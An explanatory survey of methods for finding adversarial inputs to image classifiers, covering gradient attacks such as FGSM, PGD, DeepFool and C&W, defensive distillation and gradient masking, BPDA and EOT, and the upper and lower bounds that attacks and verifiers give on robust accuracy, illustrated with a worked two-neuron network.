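# Four ways to find adversarial inputs for neural networks: gradient attacks, evolutionary search, fuzzing and verification

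## What an adversarial input is and what each kind of method can promise

An adversarial input is one that a neural network gets wrong although it differs only slightly from an input the network gets right. The best-known examples are images. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer can see, and made Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, mislabel the images. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) show a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after one pixel is changed to green. They acknowledge that the example is arguably artificial, but note that some modern cars have misread real traffic signs.

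People search for adversarial inputs partly to attack networks and partly to learn how far those networks can be relied on. For the second purpose, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because there may have been nothing to find or the search may have been poor. Only a minority of methods can determine which explanation is correct.

### Scores, margins and perturbation sets

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and computes one score for each class. For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The classifier's label for x is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants and passes each result z through an activation function, most often the ReLU, max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output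 z.

The margin m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network classifies x correctly when the margin is positive and misclassifies it when the margin is negative. A margin of zero is a tie, so x lies on the boundary between correct and incorrect classification.

"Differs only slightly" also needs a definition. The perturbation set of an input x contains every input that counts as a slight change of x, usually all points x' within a distance epsilon. Three distances dominate the literature:

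- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, max |x'i − xi|. An epsilon of 8/255 lets every colour value in an image move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, all of them at once.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the summed squared changes. It can stay small when many pixels each change a little.
- The L0 distance counts the coordinates that differ at all, however large each change is. The traffic light with one green pixel is at L0 distance 1 from the original, if one counts pixels.

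L-infinity is the usual choice in verification, partly because its perturbation set is a box, which linear inequalities can describe exactly. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three distances measures what a person would call similar. Choosing epsilon also takes judgement. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) points out that a negligible epsilon makes a robustness result uninformative, while a very large one admits inputs so altered that a different label would be reasonable. Any claim of robustness therefore holds for a particular distance and epsilon.

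For a fixed epsilon, we can ask whether the perturbation set contains an adversarial input, or equivalently whether the lowest margin in the set is below zero. We can also ask how far away the nearest adversarial input is. Papers call this distance the minimum adversarial distortion, the maximal safe radius or the robust radius. A method that fully answers the first question can also answer the second by binary search over epsilon, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

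### A network with two neurons

Real networks are too large to solve by hand, so it helps to have one that is not. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, and two ReLU neurons:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 + 0.5)

h2 = max(0, −x1 − x2 − 1)

The score of class A is always 1, and the score of class B is 0.3·h1 + 1.5·h2. A is the correct class, so the margin is m = 1 − 0.3·h1 − 1.5·h2. The inputs may take any value that epsilon allows.

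Both neurons depend on the inputs only through the sum s = x1 + x2, so the problem has only one variable. Neuron h1 is on when s is above −0.5 and h2 is on when s is below −1, so they are never on together, and three cases remain.

| Sum s | h1 | h2 | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ −1 | 0 | −s − 1 | 2.5 + 1.5s |
| −1 ≤ s ≤ −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s ≥ −0.5 | s + 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 − 0.3s |

At the centre (0, 0), the sum s is 0 and the margin is 0.85, so the network is right there. Let epsilon be 1 in the L-infinity norm. The perturbation set is then the square with both inputs between −1 and 1, and s ranges from −2 to 2. From the centre towards (1, 1), the margin falls slowly to 0.25 at the corner, which is still positive. Towards (−1, −1), it rises to 1, stays flat, and then drops steeply to 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 at the corner. This is the lowest margin in the square, and because it is negative, (−1,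 −1) is an adversarial input.

Adversarial inputs make up 1/72 of the square, a little under 1.4%. The margin is negative where 2.5 + 1.5s < 0, that is, where x1 + x2 < −5/3. Inside the square, these points form a right triangle at the corner (−1, −1). Its two short sides run along the edges from −1 to −2/3, so each is 1/3 long and the triangle's area is 1/18. The square's area is 4, and 1/18 divided by 4 is 1/72.

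The same inequality gives the robust radius. In a square that extends epsilon in each direction, the smallest possible sum is −2·epsilon, which reaches −5/3 when epsilon is 5/6. Adversarial inputs exist for every larger epsilon and for no smaller one. (The slow slope on the other side also crosses zero, at s = 17/6, but only an epsilon above 17/12 would reach it.) The L2 distance from the centre to the boundary is (5/3)/√2, about 1.18. In L0 the nearest adversarial input is one coordinate away, since lowering x1 alone to −2 is enough, but within the square of epsilon 1, changing one coordinate never produces an error.

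### Access to the network and the four families

White-box access means having the network's architecture and weights, and therefore its gradients. Black-box access means only being able to submit inputs and read outputs, with each evaluation counting as one query. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, mentions limits on the number of queries and distinguishes black-box access to the predicted probabilities from access to the predicted class alone. The guide covers only white-box testing, because robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one with less, but not the reverse. Keeping the network's details secret gives limited protection. Carlini and Wagner cite work in which attackers with black-box access trained a substitute network, attacked it, and used the resulting inputs against the original.

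Gradient attacks need white-box access. They use the gradient to find which way to change every input coordinate at once so that the margin falls, which takes little computation even with many thousands of coordinates. FGSM takes one step, PGD takes many small steps inside the perturbation set, and the Carlini and Wagner attack looks for a nearby adversarial input. AutoAttack, a standard bundle made up mostly of gradient attacks, is a common benchmark. Gradients are only local information, however, and can mislead an attack. In the two-neuron network, the margin at the centre slopes down towards the harmless corner.

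Evolutionary and random search don't use gradients. They propose changes to the input, query the network and keep the changes that reduce the margin. This works on systems whose weights are inaccessible and on models that have no useful gradient. These methods often need a great many queries, because each query returns only the scores at one point and not the gradient there.

Coverage-guided fuzzing comes from software testing, where a fuzzer mutates inputs to a program and keeps those that reach code no earlier input has run. For a neural network, the fuzzer instead records which neurons or patterns of activation its test inputs have exercised, so it usually has to read the network's internal values. It has a broader aim than the other families because it looks for a varied collection of failures, which need not all lie close to one given input. High coverage describes only the tests already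 run and puts no bound on the margins of untested inputs.

Verifiers reason mathematically about the whole perturbation set at once. A verifier can return a proof that no counterexample exists, a counterexample, or "unknown". Marabou and mixed-integer programming determine exactly whether a counterexample exists. Other tools compute a bound on the lowest margin and, if that bound is too weak, split the problem into cases. All of these methods require the network's weights and can need a lot of computation. For *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University proposed a benchmark of 60 problems built from six image classifiers trained for certifiable robustness. Even for these classifiers, complete verification was still a major bottleneck.

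### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) surveys many verifiers, all of which are sound but only some of which are complete.

Incomplete verifiers are usually incomplete because they deliberately simplify the problem. They compute a set that contains every score the network can produce on the perturbation set, but that is larger than the exact set and easier to describe. If this larger set contains no misclassification, the proof is valid. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the misclassified scores. A complete verifier works with the exact set, but in practice it is complete only if it has enough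 time to finish. Tjeng and colleagues stopped theirs after 1,200 seconds per input and point out that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one, except that a longer limit resolves more cases.

There are theoretical reasons to accept incomplete verification. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would. The paper also describes probabilistic verifiers, which may wrongly certify an input with a small probability chosen in advance, such as 0.1%.

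When gradient attacks, evolutionary search or fuzzing fail to find an adversarial input, that doesn't prove that none exists. When they do find one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input and looking at the label. A proof of robustness can't be checked this quickly, and accepting it means relying on the verifier.

### An upper and a lower bound on robust accuracy

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have no adversarial input in their perturbation set. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, but attacks give an upper bound and verifiers a lower bound.

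Run an attack on every test input that the network classifies correctly. Each success shows for certain that one more input is not robust. The inputs that survive may be robust, or the attack may have missed something, so their share of the test set, the empirical robust accuracy, can only be too high. Now run a sound verifier. Each proof shows for certain that one input is robust, while an input without a proof may be robust all the same. The proved share, called certified accuracy, can only be too low. Hence

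certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The distance between the two ends is the share of inputs about which nobody knows. (Usage is not uniform. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give "empirical robust accuracy" to the certified share, which is the lower end.)

An attack gives an upper bound on the lowest margin, and a verifier gives a lower bound. The attack's bound is the margin at any point it tries, since the lowest margin can't be higher than that. In the two-neuron network, an attack that ended at (1, 1) would show only that the lowest margin is at most 0.25, when it is actually −0.5.

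A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is, while a weak verifier makes it look less robust. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks later succeeded on every image they tried. Maleki and colleagues tested verifiers on a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where at most 48% of the inputs could be certified. A slow verifier alone certified 22%, since it often failed to converge. Running a faster verifier with looser bounds first raised the certified share to 36% on the same network and cut the time from 156 minutes to 72.

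The upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are sometimes equal. Tjeng and colleagues examined an MNIST classifier with epsilon 0.1 in the L-infinity norm. It misclassified 4.11% of the test digits either outright or under PGD, and the best earlier verifier had left 5.82% without a proof, so the true robust accuracy lay between 94.18% and 95.89%. Their complete verifier found a misclassified input for 4.38% of the digits and a proof for all the others, so the robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. The bounds can also match without a complete search. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), the certified share and the share surviving PGD are both 39.5% for one network at epsilon 2/255, on a sample of 200 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures.

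The gap between a network's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy depends heavily on how it was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, again at 2/255. The first, trained partly on the bounds that a verifier computes, keeps 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack and has a certified accuracy of 65.08%, which leaves about 3.3% of the test images undecided. The second, trained only on adversarial inputs, keeps 72.41% accuracy under attack. But the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and from that small sample Melis and colleagues estimate the second network's certified accuracy at roughly zero. Its true robust accuracy could be close to 72% or far below the first network's.

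## Gradient attacks from FGSM to C&W

Gradient attacks fall into two groups, according to whether epsilon is fixed in advance. Fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM, BIM and PGD, search the perturbation set for the point where the network does worst. Minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool and C&W, set no epsilon and look for the closest input that the network gets wrong. The group names come from *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares 102 attack implementations. When a minimum-norm attack succeeds at distance d, every perturbation set with an epsilon of at least d contains an adversarial input. A fixed-budget attack tests only the epsilon it was given, but usually needs far fewer steps.

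To use gradients, an attack needs a number that measures how badly the network does on an input. Most fixed-budget attacks use the cross-entropy loss on which the network was trained, though the margin would also work. The softmax function first turns the network's scores, also called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss L(x) is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, this equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, so raising the loss is the same as lowering the margin. With more classes, the loss depends on all the wrong classes, while the margin depends only on the highest-scoring one.

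### What one gradient costs

The gradient ∇L(x) has one entry per input coordinate, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate alone increases. Estimating the gradient by nudging each coordinate in turn takes n + 1 evaluations of the loss for n coordinates. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a single gradient would require 268,204 evaluations.

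Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass evaluates the network and stores the value of every neuron. The backward pass starts at the loss and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. It multiplies the derivatives with respect to a layer's outputs by the slopes of the activations and by the layer's weights to get the derivatives with respect to the layer's inputs. The backward pass takes about as much arithmetic per layer as the forward pass, however many coordinates the input has.

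In the two-neuron network, the margin falls by 0.3 for each unit of h1 and by 1.5 for each unit of h2. At the centre (0, 0), h1 is on and has a slope of 1 in both x1 and x2, while h2 is off and has a slope of zero. The gradient of the margin is therefore (−0.3, −0.3), with no contribution from h2, the neuron that causes the network's only errors in the square.

*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, describes the cheap gradient principle, the general result that computing an entire gradient takes as much computation as evaluating the function itself, up to a constant factor. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) adds that this constant does not depend on the number of inputs. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts it below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep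 Learning* (2026) gives 4 to 5 as common. The backward pass needs values from the function's evaluation, which must be either stored in memory or recomputed.

On any network that backpropagation can differentiate, an attack of k steps takes k forward and k backward passes, equivalent to a few times k evaluations of the network. This includes ReLU networks, since a ReLU lacks a slope only at exactly zero, where software uses a chosen value. Cinà and colleagues measure computation in passes rather than iterations, because some attacks make extra passes during restarts or internal searches that an iteration count leaves out.

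### FGSM

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the fast gradient sign method from an argument about linear models. Suppose a score is a weighted sum w·x of n inputs. A perturbation η changes it by w·η. If no coordinate may move by more than epsilon, the score rises most when every coordinate moves by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign, so η = epsilon·sign(w). If the weights have average magnitude a, the score rises by epsilon·a·n, which grows in proportion to n while the L-infinity distance stays at epsilon.

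For an input the size of Inception's, with weights of magnitude 0.01 and an epsilon of 1/255, the rise is about 10.5. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total change of about 0.02. This is why an input can withstand a lot of random noise and still be close to one that the network gets wrong.

A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks are nearly so, because designers choose activations such as the ReLU for their linear behaviour, which makes training easier. FGSM therefore replaces the loss by its tangent at x and takes the step that would be best if the tangent were exact:

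x' = x + epsilon · sign(∇L(x))

FGSM's only parameter is epsilon. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass to check whether the label changed. To target a particular wrong class, the attacker computes the loss for that class and subtracts the step (Xu, Ma et al., 2019, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*).

For logistic regression, which applies a single increasing function to a weighted sum, the tangent argument holds exactly and FGSM finds the worst point in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with epsilon 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images at the same epsilon. An epsilon of 0.25 is a large change for a greyscale image, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can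 still read the digits. Training the network on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%. Training it on FGSM images cut the rate to 17.9%, at least against FGSM.

In the two-neuron network with epsilon 1, FGSM fails to find an adversarial input. At the centre, the margin falls as x1 and x2 increase, so FGSM steps to (1, 1), where the margin is 0.25 and the network still classifies the input correctly. The tangent is exact along this path because h1 stays on and h2 stays off. But at (−1, −1), the tangent gives a margin of 0.85 + 0.6 = 1.45, while the true margin is −0.5, so the network misclassifies that input.

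### BIM and PGD

The basic iterative method, BIM, divides the single step into many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, start at x0 = x and repeat

x(k+1) = clip( x(k) + alpha · sign(∇L(x(k))) )

where the clip operation returns every coordinate to within epsilon of its original value and to the valid range of brightness. The parameters are epsilon, the step size alpha and the number of steps. Kurakin and colleagues set alpha to 1 on the scale from 0 to 255 and used the smaller of epsilon + 4 and 1.25·epsilon steps. At epsilon 8 that makes ten steps, so ten forward and ten backward passes, enough to reach the edge of the perturbation set.

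Recomputing the gradient lets the attack change direction when neurons switch on or off along the way. Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on Inception v3 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy at epsilon 2, the smallest they tried, but accuracy then fell little further until epsilon 32. BIM caused more errors at every epsilon below 48. The researchers attribute this to BIM's finer perturbations and say that a large FGSM step adds so much noise that it starts to destroy the image. They warn that none of their methods is guaranteed to cause a misclassification.

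Smaller steps do not help in the two-neuron network. With alpha at 0.25, BIM moves from the centre through (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 1). The gradient is the same at all these points, and clipping then keeps the attack in the corner.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard iterative gradient attack. After each step, PGD projects the result onto the set of allowed perturbations by moving it to the nearest point in that set. For an L-infinity box, projection is clipping. For an L2 ball, it shrinks any perturbation longer than epsilon to length epsilon. PGD also starts from a random point, which *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attack code, draws by adding noise between −epsilon and epsilon to every coordinate of the input.

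In the two-neuron network, whether a run succeeds depends on its random start. A run that starts where s is below −1 has h2 on, follows the steep slope to (−1, −1) and succeeds. If s starts between −1 and −0.5, both neurons are off, the gradient is zero and the run never moves. A run that starts anywhere else ends at (1, 1) and fails.

Mądry and colleagues attacked two networks that they had trained on PGD inputs.

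| Network | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, epsilon 0.3 | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| MNIST, epsilon 0.3 | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST, epsilon 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST, epsilon 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST, epsilon 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, epsilon 8/255 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, epsilon 8/255 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
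| CIFAR-10, epsilon 8/255 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, epsilon 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

More computation lowered the empirical robust accuracy every time. The gap between FGSM and PGD can be far larger than it is here. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM inputs at a large epsilon, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of inputs that FGSM produces but had no robustness against PGD.

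They also conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will find points with a much higher loss than PGD does. They based this on running PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of five images per dataset. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They allowed that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist, but thought gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

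PGD runs from different starting points don't always reach similar losses. In the two-neuron network, they can end at a margin of 0.25 or −0.5. A few random starts would reveal this difference in two dimensions. But an MNIST image has 784 coordinates, and the starting points that lead to a much higher loss could occupy so small a part of the perturbation set that 100,000 random starts all miss them.

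### L-BFGS and DeepFool

The earliest attack on deep image classifiers was a minimum-norm attack. Xu and colleagues describe how Szegedy and colleagues (2013) minimised a weighted sum of the squared L2 distance from the original image and the loss for a chosen wrong class, varying the weight until they had the closest image that the classifier assigned to that class. The attack, named L-BFGS after the optimisation algorithm it uses, works but is slow.

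DeepFool is much faster because it uses a formula instead of a general optimiser. For a linear function f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest L2 step from x to the boundary f = 0 is −f(x)·w / ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, takes this step, and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, the attack calculates the distance to each other class's boundary and steps towards the nearest. Each iteration therefore takes one forward pass, plus a backward pass for every class. The steps tend to stop on the boundary, so the attack finishes by lengthening the whole perturbation by 2%.

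In the two-neuron network, the margin at the centre is 0.85 and the squared length of its gradient is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so the step in each coordinate is 0.85 × 0.3 / 0.18, or about 1.417. DeepFool reaches the boundary at (1.417, 1.417) in one iteration, and the extra 2% carries it across. The input it finds is an error, but not the nearest one. Its L-infinity distance is 1.417, while the true robust radius, in the opposite direction, is 5/6, or about 0.833. Using DeepFool's distance as the radius would overstate the network's robustness by 70%.

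Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. In their tests, it found perturbations about as small as those from L-BFGS in much less time. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm and took 1.1 seconds to compute. Those from L-BFGS averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds. FGSM's averaged 12% and took 0.18 seconds, though measuring by L2 puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it changes every coordinate by the same amount.

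### C&W

Carlini and Wagner started from the same problem as L-BFGS, tried several versions of each of its parts, and kept the best. The condition "the network outputs class t" is too irregular for gradient descent to handle directly. They replaced it with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the network outputs t, and minimised

distance(x, x') + c · f(x')

for some positive constant c. Of seven candidates for f, the most effective was

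f(x') = max(0, highest logit of any class other than t − logit of t).

The function f is the margin with its sign reversed, the target class in place of the correct one, and any negative value replaced by zero. Once class t has the highest logit, f is zero and only the distance term remains in the objective, which pulls x' back towards x. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can use max(0, m(x')) instead.

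The choice of f strongly affected the results. In a test on 1,000 MNIST instances with randomly chosen target classes, the logit version always succeeded, with an average L2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its average distance was 4.35, about a quarter larger. The same difference computed from the softmax probabilities instead of the logits succeeded only 44% of the time.

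The reason is that the constant c has to balance the two terms over the whole path. Near the original image, the network is confident and the cross-entropy loss hardly responds to small changes. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2^−20 there, compared with 2^−1 at the closest adversarial input. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large at the end, where it makes the distance term negligible. The logits change almost linearly between the two images, so a loss based on them can use one constant for the whole path.

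This advantage does not necessarily carry over to fixed-budget attacks, which have no distance term to balance. PGD also uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 46.8% after 30 steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss, and slightly lower, to 45.8%, after 20 steps with cross-entropy.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective creates flat regions where the gradient is zero and the search can get stuck. Carlini and Wagner avoid both with a change of variables:

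x' = ½ · (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every value of w gives a valid pixel, and the optimiser can search over w without constraints. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Two simpler optimisers found equally good inputs but took longer.

The best c is usually the smallest one for which the attack succeeds, and a binary search finds it. In the two-neuron network, along the diagonal x' = (t, t), the squared L2 distance is 2t² and the margin is 0.85 − 0.6t, so the attack minimises 2t² + c·(0.85 − 0.6t) while the margin is positive. The minimum is at t = 0.15c. For c = 5 the attack stops at t = 0.75, well short of the boundary. At c of about 9.4 it reaches the boundary at t = 1.417, and any larger c gives the same point, because f is zero beyond it. C&W therefore ends at the same point as DeepFool, after following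 the same slope away from the nearer error. Carlini and Wagner knew of this weakness and also ran their attack from several random points near the original image.

To compare loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 Adam steps each. That takes 200,000 forward and backward passes per image and target, while FGSM needs one of each. Much of this was a safety margin, since Adam usually came close to its final result within 1,000 steps. They report that no attack took more than a few minutes per image, although their own were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks.

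The L0 distance has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributes least to the misclassification, and repeats until the L2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. The L-infinity distance depends only on the most-changed coordinate, so plain gradient descent reduces the change in one coordinate while the change in another grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% each time the search brings all changes below it.

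The L2 and L0 attacks found adversarial inputs 2 to 10 times closer to the originals than the best earlier attacks did. On Inception v3, for example, the average L2 distance to any wrong label was 0.32, against 0.91 for DeepFool. The L-infinity attack found inputs at distances comparable to those of earlier attacks but succeeded more often.

### What C&W did to defensive distillation

Defensive distillation changes the softmax during training by dividing every logit by a temperature T. The defender trains one network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it assigns to the training images. A second network with the same architecture then trains on these probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs at temperature 1.

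In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues tested defensive distillation against an attack that uses gradients to pick a few pixels to change. The attack's success rate fell from 95% to 0.5% on an MNIST network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on a CIFAR-10 network. Distillation also shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10^30. Papernot and colleagues took this to mean that the network had become smoother, so that small changes to the input no longer changed its output much. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also stopped FGSM.

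That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke defensive distillation on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They scaled down the inputs to the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The C&W attacks followed in August and defeated the defence under all three distance measures.

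The small gradients came from the softmax. A network that trains at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger to make up for the division. Carlini and Wagner found that the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. At temperature 1, the softmax takes these larger logits undivided. If the top class leads a rival by 150, the rival's probability is around 10^−65, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it stays where it started. This is called gradient masking: the defence hides the gradient but doesn't remove the network's errors. C&W computes f from the logits, before the softmax, so the rounding does not affect it.

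Dividing the logits by T again made L-BFGS work. FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Carlini and Wagner also defeated defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They crafted adversarial images on an ordinary network, requiring the wrong class's logit to exceed all others by a wide margin. With the required margin set to 40, these images fooled the distilled network every time.

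Distillation did move adversarial examples somewhat farther from the original inputs. For random target classes, the average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe the L2 attack as only slightly less effective, although the CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled. Neither increase gives nearly as much protection as the original success rates suggested.

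On MNIST, raising the temperature made the older pixel-picking attack fail more often without making the network more robust. That attack succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With C&W, the average distance to an adversarial input, which measures robustness, had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

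## Why gradient attacks miss adversarial inputs, and what AutoAttack does about it

Defensive distillation defeated the older attacks by masking the gradient. Gradient attacks also fail on undefended networks, for more ordinary reasons.

### Local optima, flat regions and restarts

A gradient attack on the two-neuron network can get stuck in two places. One is the corner (1, 1), a local optimum where the margin is lower than at every neighbouring point in the square but higher than at the opposite corner. The other is the band where the sum s is between −1 and −0.5, because the gradient there is zero.

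The usual remedy is to restart PGD from several random points and keep the best result. Suppose PGD takes small steps from a point chosen uniformly at random from the square with epsilon 1, whose area is 4.

- Starts with s below −1 fill a right triangle at (−1, −1) with short sides of length 1 and an area of 1/2. That is 12.5% of the square, and every run from there reaches the adversarial corner.
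- Starts with s between −1 and −0.5 fill a band with an area of 0.625, or 15.6% of the square. These runs never move.
- The remaining 71.9% of starts lead to (1, 1).

A single run therefore fails with probability 0.875. The probability that ten independent runs all fail is 0.875^10, or about 26%. For a hundred runs, it is about 1.6 in a million.

These odds are good only because the network has two inputs. Neuron h2 switches on when the average of the two inputs falls below −0.5. A network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, could have a margin that depends on the average input in the same way. The average of 784 independent random numbers between −1 and 1 is almost always within 0.1 of zero. The chance that it falls below −0.5 is less than 1 in 10^100, so no feasible number of restarts would help, even though the network would misclassify the input with every coordinate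 at −1.

### Poor step sizes and saturated losses

PGD with a fixed step size can stop short of the worst point if the steps are too small, or keep jumping over it if they are too large. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this can matter. It re-examines a defence that combines several CIFAR-10 networks, trained to differ in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes. The defence's designers had reported 48.4% accuracy at epsilon 0.01 against PGD with only ten steps.

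Tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%. Running 50 steps brought it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Attacking each image three times lowered it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times brought the accuracy to zero. They had seen nothing in the defence that would hide the gradient, and the original attacks had just stopped too early.

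Gradient attacks can also fail because the loss saturates. As in defensive distillation, large logits make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero. PGD can cope with tiny gradients because it uses only their signs, but a gradient of zero gives it no direction to move in. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing all the network's logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, let the same PGD attack find many more errors.

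### Defences that hide the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design makes the gradient useless to an attacker. The paper's new attacks reduced six of these to at most 9% accuracy. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

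Some of these defences "shatter" the gradient by including an operation that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones and four zeros. As the brightness changes, the output stays constant except where it jumps from one level to the next. Athalye and colleagues got round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the operation with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. If the operation returns roughly its own input, as image denoising does, the replacement can be the identity function.

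BPDA reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding on its own from 50% to zero at epsilon 0.031. When thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is lower than the 47% that the network of Mądry and colleagues kept with adversarial training alone. The thermometer network was trained against a weak attack, so its training did not include the inputs that BPDA finds.

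Randomised defences change the network or the input at random on each run, so a gradient from one run is of little use for attacking the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had considered it computationally impossible to attack the full range of random choices, but EOT reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

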